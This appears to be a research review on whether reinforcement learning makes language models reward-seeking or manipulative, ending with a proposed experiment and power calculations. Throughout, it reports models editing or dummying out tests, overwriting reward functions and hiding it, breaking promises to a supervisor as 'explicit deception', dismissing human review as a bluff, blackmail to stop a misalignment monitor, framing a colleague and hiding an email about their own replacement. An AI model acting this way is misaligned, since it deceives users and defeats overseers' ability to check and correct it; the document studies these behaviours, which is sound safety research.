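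On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader than with users. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that this version had learned its target least well. A measured lean toward the grader therefore does not prove that a model was trained to please it. Changes between versions of a model are more reliable evidence, and this version had moved toward users compared with the original.

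#### The o3 results

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its reasoning abilities. They tested three coding styles and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other parties. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change. If later checkpoints had just become better at learning from documents, every gap should have widened, so that explanation is less likely. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

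They also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool and then using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
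|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. In one example, the late checkpoint called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning and went ahead with it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar change between checkpoints.

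The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the result doesn't mean that a false belief corrupted an honest model. The documents that favored finishing the task barely changed its behavior, while those that favored honesty made it much more honest. This suggests that by late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

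This is closer to manipulation than cheating on code is, because the model deceives someone to get what it needs. But the supervisor was simulated, and the test counted broken promises without measuring any effect on a person.

The results support the objective-centered account in one way: more reinforcement learning made behavior follow the perceived reward more closely, even in choices as arbitrary as which quotation marks to use. But all four checkpoints came from one training run and shared a prior, so the study cannot show whether models with different priors would have come to behave alike.

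#### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. On one coding style in short Python tasks, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

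The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the increase. Redwood's researchers had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b was quicker to learn to seek reward and reasoned about it more openly. Together with EleutherAI's results, this suggests that the same kind of reward can change one model family much more than another.

#### The missing safety training

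The o3 checkpoints had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives some idea of how much this training matters. It compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released o3 on prompts whose instructions conflicted with a hint that an odd number would earn reward.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two. It sometimes did so even when the prompt said that humans would review its reasoning, because it had reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff. The model did not follow the hint when the prompt labeled the number a cost instead of a reward, so it was responding to more than an obvious clue.

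Safety training probably explains why the released model followed the hint less. People discussing the post disagreed about whether this training had weakened the model's tendency to seek reward or taught it to recognize tests, and the released o3 still cheats on some real tasks. Either way, the 87% figure describes an unfinished model and is not a rate for the o3 that people used.

Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed. Models also sometimes failed to recall the documents during complex tasks. Jose and Stastny's experiments are another reason for caution, because their model defended the views it had read but did not act on them.

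### Three explanations for the change

The o3 results show that the model's behavior came to depend on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show what training had built into the model.

One possibility is that training produces a single, general tendency to seek reward, because working out what a grader wants helps with almost any task. Højmark and colleagues consider this tendency likely to grow with more reinforcement learning, although they measure it separately for each kind of task and do not assume it is equally strong in all of them.

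*RL creates split personas*, posted in August 2026, proposes instead that the model learns to play different characters in different contexts. It builds on the persona selection model, in which training refines one assistant character. When an environment rewards cheating, the model learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in similar situations. Other training cancels the general lesson, but part of the narrower one survives. This is consistent with the behavior of the models that answered harmful requests written as math problems but still refused them in plain words.

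On this proposal, a character's beliefs can also change with the context. The post describes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. If training never rewards a model for concluding that a situation is real, the model may stop reaching that conclusion when it would interfere with its task. It might still judge the same situation correctly when asked. A pure reward-seeker would not benefit from this inconsistency, because it gets the most reward when its beliefs are accurate.

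The post presents no new experiments and acknowledges that split personas do not readily explain why models talk more about graders as training continues. It suggests, with about 30% confidence, that "the grader would want this" is a convenient excuse for almost any behavior. One person in the discussion accepted this as part of the explanation but added that reasoning about graders also improves scores when there is no misbehavior to excuse, which is another reason training would reinforce it.

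Turner offered a third explanation in 2025, arguing that people use "reward hacking" to mean both trying to increase the reward for its own sake and finding an unintended solution to the task. Nearly every observed case is the second kind. For example, a model that writes the expected answers into its code is exploiting a badly specified task, which does not show that it is trying to increase the reward for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

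Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. But Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

The three explanations differ most clearly in their strong forms. Suppose the streaming service has rewarded its assistant for keeping subscribers, and the assistant has learned to stall people who want to cancel.

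| What changes | One reward-seeking tendency | Split personas | Turner's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant comes to believe that the grader now rewards only accuracy | It stops stalling | It goes on stalling in chats that resemble its training | It goes on stalling until further training weakens the habit |
| The setting looks very different, but the assistant knows that the grader still counts subscribers | It goes on stalling | It stops, and other traits and beliefs change too | It stalls less as the setting becomes less familiar |
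| The assistant could falsify the subscriber count | It falsifies the count | It does so only where training has attached a cheating character | It goes on trying to keep the subscriber |

The coding-style results favor reward-seeking, because the models followed preferences that were made up for the documents. The differences between tasks suggest that context also matters. Neither result contradicts Turner's main prediction, since breaking the promise also completed the task and the model gave up nothing by following the coding styles. The number game comes closer to a conflict between reward and instructions, but one artificial choice is far from enough to show a reliable preference across many tasks.

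#### Does the kind of grader change a model's character?

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* looked for split personas inside Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared the model's activations after prompts that said a script would check the answer with those after prompts that said a human would evaluate it. They then added or subtracted this difference from the model's activations during other tasks.

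Pushing the model toward automated grading made it less agreeable, more willing to let a person die in one scenario, and more willing to leak company secrets in another. The researchers argue that a belief about what earns reward can't easily explain these changes, because there is no reason an automatic checker would reward killing anyone. They interpret the changes as a broader shift in character.

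Manipulation moved the other way in text adventure games, where pushing the model toward a human grader made it deceive and manipulate more, although it became less violent and sought less power. Early tests also suggested that it became more sycophantic. The model could have been adopting another character, but it could also have been seeking reward, since flattery and deception can influence a human grader. The experiment therefore does little to show whether the manipulation came from split personas or reward-seeking.

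A reader's follow-up gives more reasons for caution. The original prompts varied both who graded the answer and whether the grader checked correctness or overall quality. When the reader separated the two, pushing the model toward a machine grader raised its Machiavellianism score from 34 to 44, while pushing it toward checks of correctness lowered the score to 27. A random change to the activations also had large effects, with the model leaking information in 94% or 48% of trials depending on the direction of the change. Some of the dramatic results may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from anything it associates with graders.

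### A scaling test of manipulation

No published study appears to have varied both a model's initial tendency to manipulate and the amount of reinforcement learning it received. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), came closest. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues. Half of the users preferred replies that encouraged harmful behavior or echoed their politics. The researchers mainly measured how much more a model exploited these users than the others.

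The effect of model size depended on the setting. When the model played a therapist, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited users more when the model played a general assistant giving advice about habits such as smoking (+0.81) and when it answered political questions (+0.72). Larger models could earn high rewards from the therapy users with safe replies, which may explain why they exploited them less.

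Most safety tests given before training did not predict how exploitative a model would become, but sycophancy tests did in the advice setting. Models that had done better on them exploited users much less after training, with a correlation of −0.87. This suggests that a starting disposition can still matter after training on a manipulable reward. But the study included only 11 models, and model size predicted exploitation almost as well, so it cannot isolate the effect of sycophancy.

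The exploitation score of Qwen1.5-4B did not rise during the first half of training, then rose sharply and passed those of the two smaller Qwen models. A researcher who stopped at step 150 would have thought the model resistant. All the models trained for only 300 steps, and each wrote about 3,000 replies in that time, so a tactic that a model initially used in one of every thousand replies would have come up about three times without reinforcement.

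A proper test would start with copies of one model that differ in how often they manipulate but are equally good at persuasion. Every copy would have the same users, reward, penalty weight, prompt order and number of replies per prompt. These details can matter as much as the prior. For example, when Deng and colleagues reordered the same coding problems, training with their best orders took 97% longer on average than with ordinary orders to reach the point where half of the answers were cheats.

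The researchers would then train every copy for much longer than it takes manipulation to spread in the most manipulative one, repeat each run several times, and measure manipulation at regular intervals. They would also give matching copies the same amount of training under a clean objective. Without these copies for comparison, a change caused by better reasoning or better recognition of tests could look like an effect of the manipulable reward.

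## What do models do when a new chance to influence people appears?

A scaling test would measure manipulation in conversations like those rewarded during training. After release, an assistant also encounters situations that its training never covered. In some of these, called out-of-distribution influence opportunities, influencing someone would be useful but would earn no reward.

Suppose the streaming service has trained its assistant to keep subscribers and then released it. The assistant gets a new channel if it can reach the same users by other means, such as searching their old conversations or emailing them. It gets a new target if it has to deal with someone or something it didn't encounter in training, such as an AI agent that a user has sent to cancel her subscription. The influence has a new beneficiary if it would help someone other than the service. For example, a user might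 ask whether to drop her membership at a gym that partners with the service. The beneficiary could also be the assistant itself, if the company plans to replace it.

### What each account has to assume

Once training ends, the reward no longer changes the model. An instrumental control incentive is a property of the training objective, so it cannot by itself explain why a released assistant would search old conversations for signs of loneliness. The objective-centered account must also assume that training gave the model a goal resembling the reward, such as keeping subscribers or getting a high score, and that the model pursues this goal by new means. Otherwise, the account predicts only that the assistant will repeat tactics that earned rewards.

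The disposition-centered account requires traits stable enough to carry over to new situations, though not necessarily a goal. An assistant that guilt-trips departing users might have a manipulative character, or it might only have a habit of responding to the word "cancel" in a certain way. We could infer little from such a narrow habit about how the assistant would treat another company's AI agent.

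### New channels, targets and beneficiaries

In the scenario where Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer, it could read and send a company's emails. This way of influencing people was new to the model, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to the safety training, misbehavior in such scenarios fell faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

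They also found that good behavior could carry over from training quite unlike the tests. In one dataset, Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. This supports the idea that a model can acquire traits that apply in new situations, at least when the traits are good.

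The best evidence on new targets concerns models' ability to influence them. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent ask another to approve something that broke the rules, such as insecure code. Approvals rose by 31 percentage points when the researchers told the first agent to deceive the second, by 19 when they told it to persuade honestly, and by 6 when they told it to use threats. Part of the increase may have come from persistence, because these agents could keep trying after a refusal and the comparison agents could not. The results suggest that an assistant could probably influence a user's AI agent if it tried, but they don't show whether it would try without instructions.

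*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a test in which the model could benefit from influencing the user. The model sorted a user's emails into ones to read and ones to ignore. In one version, a colleague's email recommended replacing the user's email assistant, which was the model itself. In a control version, the colleague recommended replacing a different assistant. A model that hid the first email more often than the second was withholding information that threatened its own position.

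This was one of eight settings in which models could score well by doing something unintended. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model exploited the settings between 32% and 170% more often. Much of the training had involved coding and mathematics, and the average increase was 301% in coding settings but only 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models were too weak to finish the harder tasks. The results give some support to the claim that training creates a goal that carries over, but suggest that it carries over much better to familiar kinds of task.

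### Cheating that spreads to other misbehavior

Most experiments on transfer start with cheating rather than manipulation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an early example, Denison and colleagues (2024), as evidence that rewarding some exploits can lead to more harmful ones. After the full course of training, the model rarely took the most serious step, overwriting its own reward function. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also hid what it had done.

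MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported a much broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model several ways to cheat, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models and where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before any test could run. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, pretended to be aligned and reasoned about harmful goals, although the coding rewards did not depend on any of this.

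Two of this study's tests gave the model a new chance to influence people for its own benefit. In one, a company was about to install a system that could detect misaligned AI, and the model had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation. In the other, the model worked as a trading assistant. The firm would expand its AI trading program if one more human manager broke the compliance rules, so the model could gain by framing a colleague.

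Jose and Stastny's replication used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misbehavior rose as the model learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning on code was therefore probably not enough to cause the misbehavior without the cheating.

Other replications suggest the effect is fragile. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports experiments at the UK government's AI Security Institute. After learning about the cheats from documents, Olmo 3 7B framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one training run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. The rate reached 71% in a run that accidentally combined the documents with a prompt describing the cheats. But in the same runs, at most 12% of answers to general questions were misaligned.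 GPT-OSS-120B showed little wider misbehavior even when it learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that cheating on coding tasks hardly spread to other misbehavior. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of flawed coding tasks without telling them about the flaws. The models learned inventive ways to cheat, such as replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But their scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario, as it had before training.

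In new settings, these models cheated mainly when the task resembled their training or when it was obvious what would earn a reward. In one maze task, they often did not look for an available file that would have shown them how to raise their score. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. This is a problem for the objective-centered account, because a general drive is what would lead an assistant to look for new ways to influence people.

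Both models became widely misaligned after training on examples of insecure code, so the result does not mean that they are immune to broad changes in character. A commenter on the post knew of several unpublished attempts to produce wider misalignment by rewarding cheating, all of which had failed. The published studies may therefore make the spread look more common than it is.

### The same reward with a different training prompt

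MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The reward for cheating stayed the same and the model still learned to cheat, but it showed far less of the other misbehavior.

The prompt affected what the model learned, so the reward alone does not explain the result. The persona selection model explains it better, because cheating with permission, like writing insecure code on request, is little evidence of a bad character. Similarly, a streaming assistant that invents an account review in a role-play its developers have openly set up might learn less dishonesty than one that invents the review when told to be honest.

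Such a prompt also worked in Jose and Stastny's replication, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. In Olmo 3 7B, rates of blackmail and framing were highest with prompts of this kind. Without them, the model misbehaved only modestly under the same settings, so there was little to prevent.

A simpler explanation for part of the benefit is that a model with permission to cheat may do so from the start, so training has less to change. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* provides some evidence for this from Llama 3.3 70B. When the training prompt explained exactly how to cheat, the model cheated often from the beginning, and after training it cheated in almost none of the tests that lacked the prompt. With the best of the prompts that asked for cheating only in general terms, it cheated in about half of those tests. Some of the 95 runs did not fit this pattern,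 and the experiment did not measure whether cheating spread to other behavior.

### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

Inoculation prompting may also hide misbehavior from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful examples and applied common remedies, then asked them questions with and without some feature of the harmful examples. In one dataset, recipes contained poison only if they were for fish. In another, the harmful examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful chats. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers.

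| Training examples | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions that mentioned the sea, seafood or fishing |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chats | Below 0.4% | 25.0% when the answer had to be a Python string |
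| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Close to 0% | 0.41% when the answer had to be a Python string |

The prompt that produced the 8.7% figure was only a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The model gained nothing by misbehaving in reply, so a learned goal is a poor explanation. The result fits better with a character that appears only in some contexts, as the split-personas proposal suggests. But it also counts against the strong disposition-centered account, under which a model's character should show whenever it has the chance.

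Inoculation prompts could themselves become cues for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it an evil assistant. Without a prompt, the model seemed aligned, but it gave misaligned answers when a new prompt merely told it to seek the truth.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 was later given the same prompt with unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so cues may have less effect there than in most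 of these experiments, but the researchers did not test this directly.

These findings make the results on cheating harder to interpret. A reader asked Yudelson and Ivanov whether they had looked for wider misalignment in contexts that resembled coding. If their models misbehave only in those contexts, tests in ordinary conversation would miss it. A streaming assistant could likewise pass every general test of honesty and still manipulate people whenever a message mentions a billing cycle.

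None of the questions gave the models a chance to influence anyone, so the experiments show how misaligned answers depend on context but provide no direct evidence about manipulation.

### Is there a general manipulative trait?

If manipulation came from a single stable trait, a model that manipulates more than others in one situation should tend to do so elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested this with six models and 13,590 scenarios. The models had to split tokens with another agent, argue for a false claim in a debate, contribute to a shared fund, sell a product that might be defective, or rate candidates while secretly favoring one. In a sixth task, added later, they sorted a user's emails under a hidden instruction to suppress a certain topic.

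The researchers ranked the models on each of the first five tasks and compared the rankings. The average correlation was only 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations. The model that shifted opinions most in the debate was the least misleading when selling a product.

This is a more extreme version of the disagreement between persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues found, and it is evidence against one dominant trait that determines how manipulative a model is everywhere. But several features of the study make it weaker evidence against any general trait at all:

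- The tasks measured different things. The sales score counted misleading answers, the debate score measured how far jurors' beliefs moved, and the candidate score measured bias in a private rating given before any discussion. A model could be willing to mislead people but bad at winning debates.
- The rankings came from prompts that permitted manipulation. They compare how far models go with permission, which may differ from how often they manipulate without it.
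- Six models are very few. Two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.6 in one direction or the other about a quarter of the time, and no pair of tasks had a stronger correlation than that.

Some patterns carried over between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B exploited the other agents in the shared-fund game even when its instructions prohibited this, and it suppressed about a fifth of the sensitive emails despite a similar prohibition. Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost none, even with explicit permission. Models may therefore differ consistently in how they respond to permission and prohibition, although their rates of manipulation vary by task.

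The payoff also affected whether models lied. In the token-splitting task, an agent could get a larger share by overstating how much it valued the tokens. When Zaman and colleagues added a penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama hardly changed. In four other tasks, prompts that only re-emphasized the model's existing goal made little difference. These results are consistent with the objective-centered account's assumption that a model works out what helps it reach a goal, but the goal here came from the task instructions, not from an earlier reward.

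Neither account easily explains the lack of a common ranking. A manipulative trait should have produced some consistency across tasks, and so should a general drive to raise scores or keep customers. However, the six models came from different companies and differed in ability as well as training. A more direct test of a manipulative trait would be to change one model's character and check whether its manipulation rises in several tasks together.

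### A probe that separates a learned goal from a trait

Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by giving a released assistant a new opportunity to influence people, then removing the possible reasons to use it one at a time. Suppose two assistants for a streaming service have received the same rewards for keeping subscribers and manipulate equally often in familiar chats, but one had stronger honesty training beforehand. Both then gain access to users' old conversations, with no instruction to persuade anyone. The researchers record whether each assistant exploits a personal weakness it finds there.

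Under the objective-centered account, the assistant might have learned to seek a high score, or to keep users from leaving regardless of how it is scored. These two goals predict different results.

| Change to the situation | Learned goal of a high score | Learned goal of keeping subscribers | Manipulative character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant learns that its score is already fixed at the maximum | Manipulation stops | Manipulation continues | Manipulation continues |
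| The user's account has closed for good | Manipulation stops | Manipulation stops | Guilt appeals continue |
| The influence would help only a partner gym | No manipulation | No manipulation | Manipulation appears |
| The two assistants face the same opportunity | They behave alike | They behave alike | The one with stronger honesty training manipulates less |

The researchers could repeat the test with a new target by having the user's AI agent handle the cancellation. They would then measure false claims or pressure instead of appeals to loneliness.

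The fixed score comes from *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*, which describes an attempt to give Llama 3.3 70B a desire for high scores, which developers could easily satisfy. The researchers trained the model on documents about an AI with this desire and on 200 examples of its reasoning, then rewarded the model for cheating on code. When they later told it that it would get the maximum score whatever it did, it cheated about 10% of the time. A version trained on the documents but not the examples still cheated about 100% of the time.

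The probe could mislead because that second version may have cheated out of habit, or may not have understood that a fixed score removed any reason to cheat. The researchers should therefore first try the fixed-score message on an assistant they have deliberately trained to seek a high score. They also need a control message that fixes something irrelevant, such as the length of the chat, in case any such announcement makes the assistant more careful.

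Finally, researchers should write each opportunity to influence people in two styles, one similar to the training chats and one quite different. If the assistant manipulates only when the wording is familiar, it has probably learned a habit triggered by that wording, which would explain its behavior without a general goal or trait.

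## What experiment is still missing, and how should it be built?

Comparing assistants that differ only in their dispositions requires building them, and several groups have already built parts of the experiment. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Claude models on documents that said either that Claude often cheats or that it never does (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Lu, Tang and Cavallaro changed only the last 500 million tokens of a small model's pretraining (*Similar Models Learn Differently*, 2026). O'Brien, Young and colleagues used midtraining to teach models that harmful behavior belongs to a special mode, then rewarded harmful advice (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026).

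The table compares these designs with the others that come closest to a full test. "Existing models" means the researchers compared models that already differed in many ways. "Tracked" means they measured the same run at several points.

| Study | Prior varied? | Reward varied? | Compute varied? | New situations? | Was the outcome manipulation of people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Existing models | In part, by filtering | Tracked | In part | Yes, simulated users |
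| El and Zou | Existing models | In part, by audience | No | No | In part, misleading messages |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Existing models | No | Tracked | No | Yes, simulated users |
| Wei and colleagues | In part | With and without a penalty | Tracked | Yes | Yes, a simulated juror |
| Farquhar and colleagues (MONA) | No | Yes | Tracked | No | No, reward hacking |
| Tice and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, multiple-choice answers |
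| OpenAI | Yes | No | Tracked | Yes | In part, deceptive replies |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, cheating and sycophancy |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | In part | Tracked | No | No, refusals |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes | In part | Tracked | Yes | No, harmful advice |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Tracked | Yes | No, harmful answers and cheating |
| Højmark and colleagues | No | Only beliefs about it | Tracked | In part | No, coding styles and broken promises |
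| Zaman and colleagues | Existing models | Only in the prompt | No training | Yes | Yes, all simulated |

Wei and colleagues come closest to the missing experiment. They trained models from three starting points, both with and without a penalty for manipulative tactics. But none of the starting points was more manipulative than the original model, and every reward still depended on changing the juror's mind. Khursheed and colleagues describe a study by Colognese and Ward that used models with characters that favored cheating, opposed it or were neutral about it. But the study then trained all of them with a reward for cheating.

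No published study appears to have trained manipulative and honest models under both a manipulable reward and a clean one, then measured how the models treat people.

The studies that varied priors also show that measuring a model's initial behavior isn't enough. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a model whose pretraining ended with text about safety initially refused harmful requests no more often than one trained on ordinary web pages. After the same training on preferred and rejected replies, the first model's refusal rate had fallen by 24 percentage points and the second's by 32. A similar gap appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded only finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

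Hu and colleagues found something similar. Fine-tuning for helpfulness left their models with very little reward-seeking reasoning. But after training in a toy environment that rewarded cheating, the models that were earlier trained on text about Claude cheating sought reward much more than the others. The odds formula cannot represent such a difference because it treats models with the same starting probabilities as identical.

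### Three priors and three rewards

The missing experiment would cross three priors with three rewards, giving nine combinations, or cells. To create the priors, researchers would train copies of one base model on different sets of documents during midtraining, all set in the same kinds of customer conversation. The manipulative set would describe assistants that invent obstacles and play on guilt, and the honest set would describe assistants that deal plainly with the same customers. The neutral set would describe something irrelevant, such as how the assistants format their answers.

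A model trained on no extra documents would be a poor substitute for the neutral one. When O'Brien and colleagues used documents that tied their special mode to harmless behavior, such as steering every topic to baking, misaligned answers still fell by an average of 9 percentage points on the kind of question used in training and 13 points on others. Hu and colleagues also found that models trained on documents ended with lower rewards than models trained on none, so the documents had reduced their ability somewhat.

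A pilot study should determine how much text to use. O'Brien and colleagues tried between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens. Harmful advice was least common with 300 million tokens, at 26% of answers, and rose to 38% with the largest amount. The three sets should also be the same size, unlike Hu and colleagues' two sets, which had 150 million and 92 million tokens.

Reading about manipulation may not make a model manipulative. When Tice and colleagues spread documents about misbehaving AI throughout training, the misalignment rate rose by only 6 points. Anyone running the missing experiment should therefore measure how often each model manipulates in conversation, after it has learned to act as an assistant but before reward training begins. A reasonable rule would be to start reward training only if the manipulative models manipulate at least 20 points more often than the honest ones. The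 models should also be equally persuasive when told to argue honestly.

The three rewards can share a base score $q$, between 0 and 1, for how well the assistant did its job:

$$r_{\text{manipulable}} = q + b, \qquad r_{\text{clean}} = q, \qquad r_{\text{penalizing}} = q - 0.5\,m.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the user keeps her subscription and 0 if she cancels, and $m$ is 1 if a judge model finds manipulation in the chat and 0 otherwise. Each of the other rewards differs from the clean one by a single term. Honest persuasion also raises the manipulable reward, so the model can choose whether to manipulate. One judge should assign $m$ during training and a different one should measure the final result, because a model could learn tactics that the training judge misses.

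A further control could follow the design of *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), in which one copy of a model earned rewards that depended on its answers, while a "yoked" copy received the same rewards, episode by episode, whatever it answered. In this experiment, a yoked copy would receive its twin's retention bonuses regardless of what its own user decided. If it became as manipulative as its twin, the incentive could not be the reason.

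To vary compute, the researchers could save every run after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps. They would test each saved model on opportunities that training never included, such as access to a user's old chats. These should include chances to misstate facts and to act against someone. Zaman and colleagues found that misstatements depended mainly on how useful manipulation was for the task, whereas manipulative actions depended more on instructions and payoffs. Before testing a sixth task, they publicly recorded a prediction based on this pattern, and it held.

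### A clean reward for conversation

The clean reward is the hardest part to build, because almost any score that a user gives after a chat can be raised by influencing her. One solution is to use a judgment she recorded beforehand. Suppose the streaming assistant has to recommend one of twelve options, including several plans and canceling altogether:

1. Before the chat, the user describes her budget and viewing habits. She also privately rates each option from 0 to 100 for how well it would suit her.
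2. The assistant reads the description, but not the ratings, and chats with her.
3. The assistant files one recommendation, which she does not see.
4. The score $q$ is the rating she gave that option, divided by 100.

If she rated canceling at 80 and the full plan at 20, the assistant earns 0.8 for filing "cancel" even if it has just talked her into staying, so it gains nothing by changing her mind.

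One path through the user remains, because what she says in the chat can help the assistant guess her ratings. Flattery might lead her to reveal more, giving the assistant a reason to flatter her. A path-specific objective would remove this incentive by scoring the recommendation as if she had replied to a neutral message. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step. Nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to a neutral message instead of a guilt appeal.

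Simulated users avoid this problem. Researchers can store each user's answers about her needs in advance, so she gives the same information whatever the assistant's tone. With a real user, the assistant can submit its recommendation before she replies to its first message.

This reward gives an assistant no credit for changing a user's mind, even by truthfully mentioning a feature she didn't know about. A company might not want such a reward in a product, but the experiment needs one that doesn't depend on influence of any kind.

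#### Checking that the reward is clean

The simplest check uses pairs of chats that start from the same point, one with manipulative messages and one with honest messages containing the same information. The assistant files a recommendation after each chat, and the researchers compare the scores. The difference has to be very small because, with a penalty weight of 0.1, an average advantage of 0.05 points for manipulation would raise its rate from 50% to 62%, according to the odds formula. An advantage of 0.01 would raise it only to 52.5%. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 400 pairs would be enough to estimate the average difference to within 0.01.

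The researchers should also instruct a strong model to raise its score by manipulating the user. If it succeeds, the reward can be increased through manipulation, and a model might eventually learn to do the same in ordinary training. During the real training runs, they should keep comparing the scores of manipulative and honest chats, because manipulation could become associated with better recommendations as the model learns.

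Finally, they should choose the learning rate and other settings before seeing how many users stay, because Krueger and colleagues showed that selecting among training runs can bring back an incentive that the reward had left out.

### How many training runs?

Suppose one model manipulates in 10% of conversations and another in 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of conversations needed with each model is

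$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.1\times0.9+0.2\times0.8]}{0.1^2}\approx 196.$$

About 200 conversations per model are therefore enough to compare these two models. To compare two ways of training, researchers also have to repeat each training run with different random choices, because models trained the same way could still behave differently.

If the manipulation rates of runs trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two methods takes

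$$n = 2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times\left(\frac{8}{10}\right)^2\approx 10$$

runs per method. Holding many more conversations with each model would hardly help. With 200 conversations, chance already adds only about 2.5 points of error to each model's measured rate.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs. For example, testing whether the manipulable reward raises manipulation by 10 points more in manipulative models than in honest ones means comparing two differences across four cells. This doubles the variance, so each cell needs about 20 runs.

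The figure of 8 points is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method for a 10-point difference | Runs per cell for a 10-point interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 | 5 |
| 8 points | 10 | 20 |
| 16 points | 40 | 80 |
| 45 points | 318 | 635 |

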